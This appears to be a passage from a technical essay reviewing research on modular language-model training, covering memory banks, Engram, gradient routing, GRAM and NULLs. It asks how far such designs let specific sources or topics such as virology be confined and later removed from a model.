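
### Memories fetched by topic

Apple's *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, by Hadi Pouransari and colleagues, tests this more directly. Before training, they sorted 3.2 billion web documents by similarity into 16 clusters, split each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and continued until they had four levels. Each cluster can have its own block of weights. To process a document or a question, the system finds the nearest cluster at each level and attaches the matching blocks to the feed-forward layers of a small shared model.

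Their smallest model has 160 million shared weights and uses three of the levels:

| Level | Number of blocks | Weights per block (millions) | Weights in the bank (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (broadest) | 16 | 13.8 | 220 |
| 2 | 256 | 3.4 | 881 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.86 | 3,523 |

The model therefore uses 18 million of the bank's 4.6 billion weights to answer a question. Training changes the shared weights with every document, so later documents on other subjects can overwrite a rare fact. A third-level block changes only for documents in its own cluster, on average one in 4,096, and those documents have similar content.

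The bank helped most with rare facts. Pouransari and colleagues asked models for the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. For the 20% of elements that appear least often in the training data, a model with 1.4 billion shared weights scored 17% without the bank and 83% with it, though the version with the bank had also trained on twice as many tokens in total. To control for the extra training and weights, they trained a "generic" block, which was the same size as the fetched blocks but was used for every question. Across seven tests that require specific knowledge, the model scored 51.3% with the generic block and 54.9% with fetched blocks. On six tests of common knowledge, the scores were 64.4% and 64.5%.

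This is good evidence that a bank can specialise in rare knowledge, but weaker evidence that the shared part loses that knowledge. A model with 410 million weights, trained without a bank, scored 41.1% on the specific-knowledge tests. The shared part of a model trained with a bank on the same number of tokens scored 41.8% with the generic block. Pouransari and colleagues suggest that the bank takes over rare knowledge and so frees the shared part for common knowledge. The shared part did score higher on common knowledge (55.5% against 53.2%), but its score on specific knowledge was no lower. That isn't surprising, because it had already trained on a trillion tokens before the bank was added, and afterwards one training step in 17 still used no fetched blocks.

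They also found that blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the bank cut the 410-million-weight model's accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%. This kind of removal doesn't suit a publisher, however, because it takes away what everyone wrote about a topic and leaves what the publisher wrote about other topics.

Even a single fact may not be stored in a small block. The largest model correctly gave the atomic number of fermium as 100. It still did so when Pouransari and colleagues replaced the second- and third-level blocks with wrong ones, although it no longer gave details about the element's discovery. It answered 92, uranium's number, only when they also replaced the first-level block. In this example, the answer depended on a block trained on roughly 200 million documents.

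### Looking up word sequences

DeepSeek's Engram selects memory entries based on the words in the text. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) begin by observing that a transformer uses several layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person, when a table could supply that information directly.

At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, after removing differences such as capital letters. A hash function, a fixed arithmetic rule, converts each sequence into a row number in a table of trained vectors. Different sequences sometimes get the same row number, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each length and joins the resulting vectors into one vector e. Two further tables turn e into a key k and a value v. The model then compares k with its current internal vector h, after normalising both, to decide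 how much of v to use:

α = σ(h · k / √d), output = α · v

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the stored vector doesn't fit the context, α is close to zero and the lookup has little effect.

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model. Both have 26.7 billion weights, use 3.8 billion of them for each token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. Engram has 55 selectable experts per layer instead of the other model's 72, and puts the weights this saves into a memory of 5.7 billion weights.

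| Test | Without Engram (%) | With Engram (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about rare subjects (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 2.2 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| Knowledge across subjects (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| Questions about a passage (DROP) | 55.7 | 59.0 | 3.3 |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |

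(The paper's abstract gives the gain on MMLU as 3.4.) The memory clearly improves reasoning, and by more than it improves recall of trivia. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that Engram reduces the work the early layers have to do. The internal vectors in its fifth layer most resemble those in about the twelfth layer of the other model, which leaves more layers for other work.

Cheng and colleagues then switched off the Engram memory in the trained model. The model kept 29–44% of its original score on factual tests, with TriviaQA the lowest, but 81–93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the model stores facts mainly in Engram.

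That conclusion is too strong. The model built without Engram scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, and adding Engram raised the score by only 1.9 points. With the memory switched off, the Engram model kept 29% of its score. That is about 15%, less than half of what an ordinary 4-billion-weight model scored in the same study (33.0%). Much of the fall more likely occurred because the later layers had learned to rely on Engram to recognise names. Without it, the model may fail to recognise "Princess of Wales" and so be unable to recall a fact about her that is stored elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues warn that switching the memory off puts the model in a situation it never met in training. As with Co-LMLM, a fairer test would first retrain the model on unrelated text with the memory off.

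The reading scores have the opposite problem, because a model can still get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Cheng and colleagues describe factual recall and reading as the two extremes, which implies that the losses on reasoning fell between them. Switching off this memory would therefore probably damage reasoning as well.

Engram's memory isn't specifically a store of rare knowledge, either. It responds strongly to fixed phrases, many of them common, such as "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way". When Cheng and colleagues reserved part of a fixed-size memory for four-token sequences, which are rarer, the loss got slightly worse. Although each input uses little of the memory, much of its content is shared across many inputs.

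### What would it take to give slots to sources?

All three designs sort knowledge to make better use of computation or storage, and none provides attribution. An operator can record which slots an answer used, but those slots may have learned from thousands of sources. In Engram, every publisher that prints "Alexander the Great" changes the same rows, and unrelated phrases sometimes share a row too. The contents are also vectors, which nobody can read as one reads a stored sentence. (Later designs may improve on this, and *Lngram v2* (2026) advertises "interpretable discrete representations" in its title.)

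None of these studies assigned slots to sources. Pouransari and colleagues propose linking ownership of data to ownership of memory blocks, but they did not test this. They also cite memorisation sinks, which set neurons aside for memorised text during training so that a developer can discard those neurons later.

Product keys would make the assignment itself fairly simple. For example, each publisher could have one half-key in the first list, which would give it 1,000 slots. Training on a publisher's text would read and update only its slots, and blocking its half-key would withdraw them all. To answer a user's question, the model would search the slots of every publisher the user is allowed to consult, since a question rarely indicates who published the answer. The second list of half-keys would have to stay fixed, because otherwise training on any publisher's text would change it.

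The shared part is harder to deal with because, as with RETRO, it can learn the publisher's facts itself, and blocking the slots will not remove them. One remedy is to freeze the shared part, as Pouransari and colleagues did in some experiments. They trained the 16 main branches of the bank as separate jobs, so no branch learned from another's documents. On the specific-knowledge tests, the 160-million-weight model scored 39.2% with a frozen shared part and 40.3% when everything trained together. If each branch belonged to one publisher, deleting a branch would leave the others exactly as if it had never been trained. However, the shared part had already been trained on the same collection of documents, and a publisher could withdraw completely only if its text had been left out of that training.

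The shared part can be an existing model. Pouransari and colleagues also added memories to frozen public models, raising Gemma 3 270M's accuracy on atomic numbers from 1.7% to 49.2%. In *MLP Memory*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) likewise left the original model unchanged. They trained a separate module of one billion weights to imitate the nearest-neighbour search of kNN-LM, then mixed its predictions with those of the original model. Average scores on five question-answering tests rose by 12.3% for Mistral-7B and 7.8% for Llama-2-7B, relative to the models alone.

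Switching that module off restores the original model, but it removes all the sources together. An operator could delete one publisher's entries from a kNN-LM store, but Wei and colleagues compress such a store from 40 terabytes to about 4 gigabytes, and the compressed version no longer has separate entries. Training one module for each publisher would make it possible to remove a single publisher again, but would require a billion weights per publisher.

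Size is a problem even with much smaller blocks. Apple's third-level blocks have 860,160 weights each and are trained on about 780,000 documents on average. If the same 3.2 billion documents came from 10 million publishers, each publisher would have 320 documents on average, and giving each one a block of that size would take 8.6 trillion weights. Most blocks would have far too little training text. Smaller blocks would reduce the storage. Grouping small publishers together would give each block more text, but publishers in a group could no longer withdraw separately.

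## Can training confine chosen data to removable modules?

Training can confine chosen data to removable modules fairly well if the data carry labels and fall into a few broad categories. One method is GRAM, which the software company AE Studio developed with the AI developer Anthropic in 2026. After an operator deletes GRAM's virology module, the remaining model predicts virology papers about as badly as one that never trained on them. Another method, NULLs, makes single Wikipedia articles removable, though in its tests the model was told which article each question came from. Both methods try to keep the shared part of the model from learning the confined data, whereas the memory banks described above provided a place to store rare knowledge but left the shared part free to learn it too.

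### Choosing which weights learn

Under gradient routing, a training example's label decides which weights its gradient may change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by replacing a layer's output a with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

The term stop(a) has the same value as a, but the training procedure treats it as a constant and sends no gradient back through it. The sum always equals a, so the prediction doesn't change. The gradient passes where the mask m is 1 and stops where m is 0. Suppose a layer has one general neuron and one virology neuron, and a sentence about viruses gives them gradients of 0.4 and 0.6. With the mask (0, 1), only the second gradient gets through, so the weights that feed the general neuron don't change.

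Cloud and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits. A small network compressed each image into 32 numbers and redrew the image from them. They let the digits 0–4 train only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5–9 only the last 16, with a penalty on large values. A separate decoder, trained afterward on the last 16 numbers alone, could redraw a 7 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation is hard to achieve because an encoding learned from one half of the digits is normally good enough to redraw the other half.

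They also trained a language model with 28 million weights on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. They added extra neurons, routed words in the forest stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on the other stories to repair the damage. When some of the forest stories had no label, the resulting model was worse at predicting forest stories than a model trained with only the labelled ones filtered out. The model also got worse at predicting the other stories, and this decline grew with the amount of data they routed.

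Cloud and colleagues attribute the success with missing labels to an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled stories builds forest-related features in the extra neurons. Those neurons also run on the unlabelled forest stories and help to predict them, so the other weights have less error to correct. In a separate test, they routed a single token, "California", to one number in the model's internal vector. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which they had not routed.

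A larger test worked less well. In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens such as "virus" and "genome" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on web text and tried to restore its virology knowledge with two example documents. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology text, but only 0.03 higher on web text. The neurons held some virology knowledge, but the rest of the model had also come to depend on them for ordinary web text.

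### Two problems with strict masks

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) examined this dependence in *Memorization Sinks*. To let a model learn from repeated stories in its training data without memorising them, they trained one set of neurons (the memorisation neurons) on those stories and the rest (the general neurons) on all other text. The general neurons learned more slowly because they weren't trained on the repeated stories. The longer the model had trained, the more its performance fell when they removed the memorisation neurons. Those neurons had taken part in every prediction, so the general neurons had adjusted to their output.

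Memorisation sinks are an alternative in which every sequence trains the shared neurons and also activates its own subset of a pool of "sink" neurons. In the main small-scale experiment, 70% of the neurons were shared, and each sequence activated 30% of the sink neurons.

The shared neurons can memorise text, but updates from other text keep overwriting what they store. If a story appears once every 1,000 steps, for example, the shared neurons receive 999 updates from other text between appearances, while each of the story's sink neurons receives only about 300. The sinks therefore retain more of the story. Once they predict it well, the shared neurons have little error left to correct. Similarly, when Co-LMLM can copy a date from its context, its weights have little left to learn. The shared neurons keep relearning grammar because it appears in every sequence.

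The separation was partial. An ordinary model that saw 100 stories 128 times each had a loss close to zero on them. Removing the sinks from a model trained with them raised its loss to about two-thirds of what a model that had not memorised the stories would have. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, the method closed at least half of the gap between repeated and new stories, and the models did about as well on new stories as ordinarily trained models. The method still worked when 10% of the repeats had wrong identifiers, but worked much less well at 50%.

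Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, kept the strict mask and dealt with the dependence differently. Their method, SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking), reserves some neurons and attention heads for restricted text and treats the training data in three ways:

1. On text labelled as restricted, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights learn.
2. On text labelled as general, training sets the reserved weights to zero, so the other weights have to predict without them.
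3. On unlabelled text, all the weights predict and learn.

They tested SGTM on Wikipedia with a model of 254 million weights, using a classifier to label biology articles. At any given level of ability on other topics, the model's loss on biology was higher than when they filtered biology articles out of the training data, and even higher than when they also filtered out medicine, chemistry and earth science. SGTM needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

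Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology to see how quickly the knowledge returned. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens to match an ordinary model's loss, the same as with the stricter filter and slightly more than with the weaker one (85 million). RMU, an unlearning method, tries to remove knowledge from a finished model by scrambling its internal representations of the unwanted text. A model treated with RMU needed only 13 million tokens.

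Another experiment used English and Spanish stories to measure leakage from unlabelled Spanish text into the general weights. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but even the largest is tiny by current standards.

### How GRAM works

SGTM gives one model with one removable part. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several parts that an operator can switch on and off independently. GRAM stands for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It puts a small extra feed-forward block for each restricted category beside the normal "core" block in every layer:

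output = core(x) + m₁ · E₁(x) + m₂ · E₂(x) + …

Each E is one category's module, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the text's label determines which modules are on, and afterwards the operator chooses. There is no learned router. All categories share the attention blocks and the core.

On virology text, the general weights and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from this text, but the general weights learn from it only with a probability that Roland and colleagues set to 0.3 for their children's stories and 0.5 for their experiments on real data. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the method more simply, with the general weights frozen whenever the model trains on restricted text. In the real-data experiments, they were frozen for only about half of that text, so they did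 learn directly from virology papers.

On general text, GRAM switches on a randomly chosen module with probability 0.5 for the stories and 0.2 for real data. This teaches the model to handle general text whichever modules the operator leaves on.

### Measuring removal in units of training

To measure the results, Roland and colleagues train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data and record how its loss falls on each category. They fit the curve L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the number of training steps, and read it backwards:

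compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the ordinary model)

The compute ratio is the fraction of the ordinary model's training after which it was as good as the tested model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology after s steps is L(s) = 8 · s^(−0.1), so its final loss is 3.18. If a model with its virology module off has a loss of 3.41, the ordinary model reached that level after about 5,000 steps, and the compute ratio is 0.5. The two losses differ by only 7% because, late in training, large amounts of computation reduce the loss only slightly. A ratio above 1 means the tested model does better than the fully trained ordinary model.

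Without random activation of modules during training, the story model scored 0.98 on this scale for general stories with all modules off, but 0.87 with one on. When a random module was on for every general story in training, the score with all modules off fell to 0.79, because the core had never been trained without a module. Intermediate settings gave about 0.93 whether all modules were off or one was on.

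### Children's stories with removable topics

The first experiment used two million synthetic stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million weights, in which four topics, including "Alien Encounters" and "A Deadline or Time Limit", had their own modules. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, one without any of the four topics and four that each included one of them.

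The table gives average compute ratios. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. DEMix, an earlier design, gives each category a full-sized block and has no shared core. The last column gives the score after fine-tuning on 128 stories from each removed topic. The bottom two rows come from a separate test that varied how often training on the four topics updated the general weights.

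| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| GRAM, general weights never learn | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, general weights always learn | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

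The filtered models score 0.78 on topics excluded from their training data, because most of the knowledge needed to predict a simple story is the same for every topic. That leaves little topic-specific knowledge to remove, and GRAM removes about the right amount. In one sample, a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home. The model continues the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module is on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

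GRAM's match with filtering depends partly on the chosen setting, 0.3. When the general weights never learn from the four topics, GRAM scores lower on the removed topics than a model that never saw them, probably because its general weights are worse at stories of any kind. When the general weights always learn from the topics, GRAM scores well above that model. At 0.3, some leakage into the general weights and a slight general weakness may roughly cancel out, and the average loss would look the same as after clean removal. A publisher would want a more direct test, such as asking the model for facts found only in the publisher's texts.

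DEMix did badly because each of its blocks had to learn English from its own share of the stories. This supports OpenMined's view that common knowledge belongs in a part trained on data from every source.

### Virology, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens from each of four restricted domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and Lisp code, which they used to represent a company's private codebase. Each module had 49 million weights.

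Roland and colleagues mainly compared GRAM with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A LoRA adapter keeps a large table of weights W frozen and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A. The model then uses W + BA, and training changes only B and A. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and trained one adapter for each domain. Each adapter had as many weights as a GRAM module.

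Both methods came close to the filtered models on general text, on the domains they kept and on the domains they removed. Filtering needed a separate training run for each of the five configurations, while the other two methods each used the computation of one run. With its virology module on, GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology, compared with 0.95 for LoRA. Roland and colleagues could also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As they increased that number, the score on the module's domain rose smoothly and the score on general text stayed the same.

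In a few sample sentences, switching off the nuclear physics module raised the loss on words like "fission" and "scission" but hardly changed it on grammatical words. The researchers chose these sentences as illustrations, but the pattern is what general separability predicts.

To imitate an attacker, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from the removed domain, for up to 200 passes. This undid most of MaxEnt's effect, while GRAM and LoRA resisted about as well as filtering. They expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

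For a publisher that wants to withdraw its data, LoRA has an advantage that these scores don't measure. Deleting all the adapters leaves exactly the model that was trained on general text alone, which the restricted data cannot have affected. GRAM can't guarantee this, because its general weights learned from some of the restricted text. But LoRA did noticeably worse on general text in the story experiment, and Roland and colleagues say their experiments favour LoRA because they used little restricted data and made only one pass over it.

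The modules also divide the data by subject rather than by owner. The preprint server arXiv supplied the cybersecurity papers, some of the nuclear physics papers and the general papers, so deleting any one module wouldn't remove all of arXiv's contribution. All the virology papers came from the repository Europe PMC, but an individual journal in that repository wouldn't have its own module.

### Several modules at once

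Four modules can be turned on or off in 16 combinations, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. With all four GRAM modules on, the model predicted virology as well as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all of them on. But adding four LoRA adapters together made the model worse in every category. Roland and colleagues don't yet have a clear explanation for the difference.

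This is encouraging for synthesizability, since parts that disrupt each other could not work together on one query. But the test measured how well the model predicts text from each domain separately, and it included no question that needs facts from two modules.

### When half the labels are missing

Roland and colleagues also trained models with 400 million weights after removing the labels from half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general. GRAM switched on every module for this text and updated all the weights. With the modules off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the restricted domains, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96, slightly worse than filtering at 0.99.

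Absorption would explain this, as in Cloud's forest stories. The virology module would have learned most of what could be learned from the unlabelled virology papers. That result should suit a developer who wants to keep dangerous virology knowledge from the public.

This result would be wrong for a publisher's withdrawal. Suppose one publisher supplied the labelled half of the virology papers, and the unlabelled half came from others that had not asked to withdraw. If the first publisher withdrew, the right standard would be the filtered model, which still learned from the unlabelled papers and scored 0.85. GRAM's score of 0.60 would mean that it had also removed much of what the other publishers contributed. The absorption that makes removal by subject more robust therefore makes removal by source less precise.

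The missing half of the labels was also chosen at random, so the labelled papers were representative of the unlabelled ones. Real labelling errors are more likely to involve unusual cases, such as a passage of virology in a history book, which may be too different from the labelled papers for a module to absorb. The classifier in the SGTM experiment presumably made some such errors. Roland and colleagues list non-random errors as an open question for GRAM.

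### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the real-data experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the amount of text in proportion. GRAM and LoRA performed close to a filtered model at every size. As the models grew, all three fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed domains and recovered less from fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model trained on virology papers mostly learns generic language that it could learn from any text, while a large one learns more that is specific to virology.

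The trend is less certain at the two largest sizes, where the researchers trained only one model of each kind. At 5 billion weights, they also changed how GRAM combines small batches, so that gradients from general text no longer diluted a module's updates. At smaller sizes, they had made up for this dilution by sampling restricted text more often. They didn't reduce this extra sampling at 5 billion weights, and the model's score on the domain it kept was higher than they intended. In a check at 200 million weights, the same change to batching raised that score from 0.75 to 1.11 but hardly affected removal. GRAM's results at 5 billion weights are therefore not strictly comparable with those at smaller sizes.

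Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better in absolute terms at the removed subjects, such as virology, even when the compute ratio falls. The ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of its own size, and a tenth of the 5-billion-weight training run uses about a thousand times as much computation as the whole 50-million-weight run. The larger models' advantage need not come from leakage, because a large filtered model also gets better at virology by learning more general science. This remaining ability matters more to someone worried about weapons than to a publisher.

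After this kind of training, developers normally use instruction tuning to teach a model to answer requests. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would weaken the separation. They measured only how well the models predict text. Anthropic describes the research as preliminary and has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models.

No one has tried GRAM with thousands of owners. The most modules tested was 20, in the story model, and removal became slightly less complete as the number rose from 4 to 20. If each of 1,000 publishers had a module the size of the virology one, the modules would hold 49 billion weights in total, about 60 times as many as the model the virology module was attached to.

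### A set of neurons for every article

NULLs avoids this growth by letting sources share neurons in different combinations. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) developed it from memorisation sinks at about the same time as GRAM. A source's name seeds a random number generator, which picks the source's sink neurons. The same name always gives the same neurons, so the system doesn't need to store the assignment.

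The NULLs model had one billion weights and was trained on Wikipedia, with each of its six million articles as a source. Every layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, of which each article used 100. Each sink therefore served about 75,000 articles, but two articles had on average only 1.25 sinks in common per layer. As with memorisation sinks, every article also trained the shared neurons. NULLs relies on interference from other articles to keep rare facts out of the shared neurons, whereas GRAM blocks some of the updates directly.

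To test removal, Ghosal and colleagues turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and calculated

truth ratio = probability of the right answer / average probability of plausible wrong answers

with an adjustment for the length of the answers. They counted a fact as known if the ratio was above 1. To withdraw an article, they used the sinks of the most similar other article in its place. Facts that several articles stated hardly changed. Most facts that appeared in only one article disappeared, and the exceptions were largely facts that a model retrained without the article could also work out. Two unlearning methods damaged the shared facts about as fast as they removed the article's own.

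For a single small source, the closest match so far to a filtered model comes from Ghosal and colleagues, who also used NULLs to remove the seven Harry Potter books from a model trained mostly on web text. With the books' sinks turned off, the model matched one that had never seen the books, both before and after an attempt to restore them by fine-tuning. The same attack reversed an unlearning method within ten steps. The separation did little harm to general ability. The model averaged 56.0% on four standard tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model. Both models scored close to guessing on one of those tests, however, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

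If each of the thousand sites carrying the news exclusive were a source in NULLs, the story would end up in the shared neurons because it recurs. Differential privacy would also treat it as shared. In GRAM, the story's label would determine where it is stored, so a newspaper could keep control of it, but only if someone had found and labelled enough of the copies.

Ghosal and colleagues gave the model more help in the Wikipedia test than a user normally could. For each question about an article that was still available, they switched on that article's sinks. In ordinary use, the system would first have to find which of six million articles holds the answer, as a retrieval system does. They also switched on only one source at a time, so the test doesn't show whether the model could combine two.

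Switching an article off this way leaves its contents in the weights, and anyone with the model and the random number generator could switch it back on. Ghosal and colleagues say an operator could remove an article permanently by setting its sinks to zero, but they don't test this in their experiments. Each deletion would disable 1.25% of the pool, including sinks that other articles use, and about 55 deletions would disable half of it.

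## Can a network learn where the boundary lies?

GRAM's designers chose in advance which weights each category of text would train. A training procedure can also sort the weights as it runs, but the developer has to add a rule for doing so, because the prediction loss alone doesn't favour one boundary over another. Researchers tried two such rules in 2026. Both produced parts of a model that specialise in subjects such as law or medicine, but neither produced a part that holds what one source contributed.

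### One prediction, many boundaries

Suppose a model's prediction for text x from source s is the sum of a shared term and a source term:

prediction = c(x) + dₛ(x)

If we add 5 to c and subtract 5 from every dₛ, the predictions and the loss stay the same, so the shared part could hold nearly everything or nearly nothing. The difference appears only when someone switches off a source term, which ordinary training never does.

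For illustration, suppose three sources give the values 10, 10 and 13 for the same quantity. A model can fit all three exactly with any shared value, so a developer who wants a particular split has to penalise some of the terms. The result depends on the penalty:

| What the developer penalises | Shared value | Source terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any number | Whatever is left over |
| Squares of the source terms | 11 | −1, −1, 2 |
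| Absolute values of the source terms | 10 | 0, 0, 3 |
| Squares of the shared value and the source terms | 8.25 | 1.75, 1.75, 4.75 |

Squaring penalises large terms disproportionately, so it spreads the disagreement over all three sources. The penalty is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 with a shared value of 11, compared with 9 for a shared value of 10. With absolute values, the penalty is 3 at 10 and 4 at 11, so the model treats 10 as common and 13 as an exception. The penalty in the last row resembles weight decay, a standard training setting that penalises all large weights. It puts the shared value below every value the sources reported.

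If the third source withdraws, the shared value should be the one that a filtered model would have, which is 10. Under the squared penalty it is 11, so part of the withdrawn source has leaked into the shared part. No other fixed value would solve this for every source, because a filtered model without the first source would have a shared value of 11.5. Under the absolute-value penalty, 10 is acceptable whichever source withdraws. (When only 10 and 13 remain, every value between them has the same penalty, so even this rule doesn't always give a unique answer.)

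The absolute-value rule is close to OpenMined's picture, in which most sources add nothing to the shared knowledge and a few add something of their own. But the rule amounts to a majority vote. If the 13 is a newspaper's exclusive and one of the other two sources copies it, the values become 10, 13 and 13. The shared value becomes 13, which leaves nothing in the newspaper's own store to withdraw. A privacy filter has a similar effect.

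### What ordinary training chooses

Without an explicit rule, training still ends at one of the possible solutions. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) calculates which one for simple networks. It leaves out the nonlinear step between layers so that an exact formula can describe the whole course of training.

One of their datasets describes eight objects. Each object has three two-valued features (size, shape and colour) and a position that no other object has. Some outputs depend only on the features, and others are unique to each object. To produce an output that depends on colour, the network can use the colour itself or memorise the answer for each position. Both methods fit the training data equally well.

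Jarvis and colleagues proved that an ordinary network always uses both routes to some extent. Their formulas imply that the share of a feature-based output that comes through the feature is

2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + k·r²)

where 2ⁿ is the number of objects, k is how many times the input repeats the position code, and r is the strength of that code. With eight objects and k = r = 1, the share is 8/9, and the remaining 1/9 comes from memorised positions. With 1,024 objects it is 99.9%. So the separation is never exact, but the mixing can be very small for a feature that many examples have in common.

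Giving each kind of output its own module removed only part of the mixing. Exact separation also required giving each module only its own kind of input, so someone had to know the boundary in advance.

In a more realistic test, networks received images of three handwritten digits side by side and identified both the individual digits and the whole number from 0 to 999. On new images, a network with separate layers for the two tasks made almost no errors on the individual digits, while a single network made more. Both halves of the separated network received the same images, so even incomplete separation can help a great deal.

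### Sorting weights by their gradients

*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) sorts the weights of an ordinary dense model into a shared module and one specialised module for each domain, such as code or law. It bases the sorting on whether different kinds of text change the same weights in the same direction.

The method first divides each table of weights into groups, such as the weights of one attention head or of 128 feed-forward neurons. Even in the smallest model that Meng, Tang and Wong tested, one feed-forward group has about 98,000 weights, so the boundary is coarse. Each group has a set of assignment weights, s₀ for the shared module and sₖ for the module of domain k. They add up to 1 and start out equal. Every training update goes as follows:

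1. For each domain k, compute the group's gradient gₖ on text from that domain alone.
2. Score the group for the shared module: u₀ = the average of cos(gₚ, g_q) over all pairs of domains. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. Score it for each specialised module: uₖ = ‖gₖ‖ / Σⱼ‖gⱼ‖ − the average of cos(gₖ, g_q) over the other domains. This is high when domain k has a large gradient that the other domains don't share.
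4. Raise the assignment weights of the modules with higher scores, and update the group's own weights:

new weights = old weights − η · Σₖ πₖ (s₀ + sₖ) gₖ

Here πₖ is the domain's share of the training mixture. If a group belongs entirely to the shared module, s₀ is 1 and every domain trains its weights as usual, while only code trains the weights of a group that belongs entirely to the code module.

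Suppose there are two domains, code and law, and a group has two weights. If the gradient is (3, 4) for code and (4, 3) for law, their cosine is 0.96. The shared score is 0.96 and both specialised scores are 0.5 − 0.96 = −0.46, so the group moves towards the shared module. If the gradients are instead (3, 0) and (0, 1), the cosine is 0. The shared score is 0, the code score is 0.75 and the law score is 0.25, so the group moves towards the code module.

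The assignments depend on a formula that the designers chose, and the prediction loss has no direct effect on them. If six domains have gradients of equal size, with the same cosine c between every pair, the shared score is c and each specialised score is 1/6 − c. The shared module is therefore chosen whenever c is above about 0.08, which is fairly weak agreement. A different formula would put the boundary elsewhere.

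### What happens when a module is removed

Meng, Tang and Wong trained a model with 160 million weights on six artificial tasks, such as reversing a string of digits or adding two numbers. They also applied CORTEX to two existing language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, using web pages, code, mathematics, biomedical abstracts, court decisions and short reasoning puzzles. They then removed one specialised module at a time and measured the loss on its own domain and on the other five. As a control, they trained models the same way, but with fixed random assignments.

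| Model | Assignments | Rise in loss on own domain | Rise in loss on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | Learned | 0.1901 | 0.0064 |
| 160M | Random | 0.0097 | 0.0086 |
| Qwen3-8B | Learned | 0.1557 | 0.0106 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 0.0374 | 0.0108 |
| Qwen3-32B | Learned | 0.1657 | 0.0059 |
| Qwen3-32B | Random | 0.0298 | 0.0097 |

The selective lesion score is the difference between the last two columns. The learned modules score 0.184, 0.145 and 0.160, so removing a module mainly affects the domain it belongs to.

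The random control exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Random assignments tend to split each group among several modules, so removing one module takes away less of the group. A stricter control shuffled the learned assignments among groups in the same table and removed an equal amount of weight. This lowered the score from 0.184 to 0.055 for the small model and from 0.145 to 0.043 for Qwen3-8B, so most of the effect depends on which groups the module contains.

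The shared module also helped. Without it, the small model answered 95.6% of the artificial problems correctly instead of 97.6%, and the lesion score fell on all six tasks. When every group has to go to a specialised module, weights that several tasks need presumably end up in one task's module, so removing that module harms the other tasks too. Meng, Tang and Wong ran this test only on the artificial tasks.

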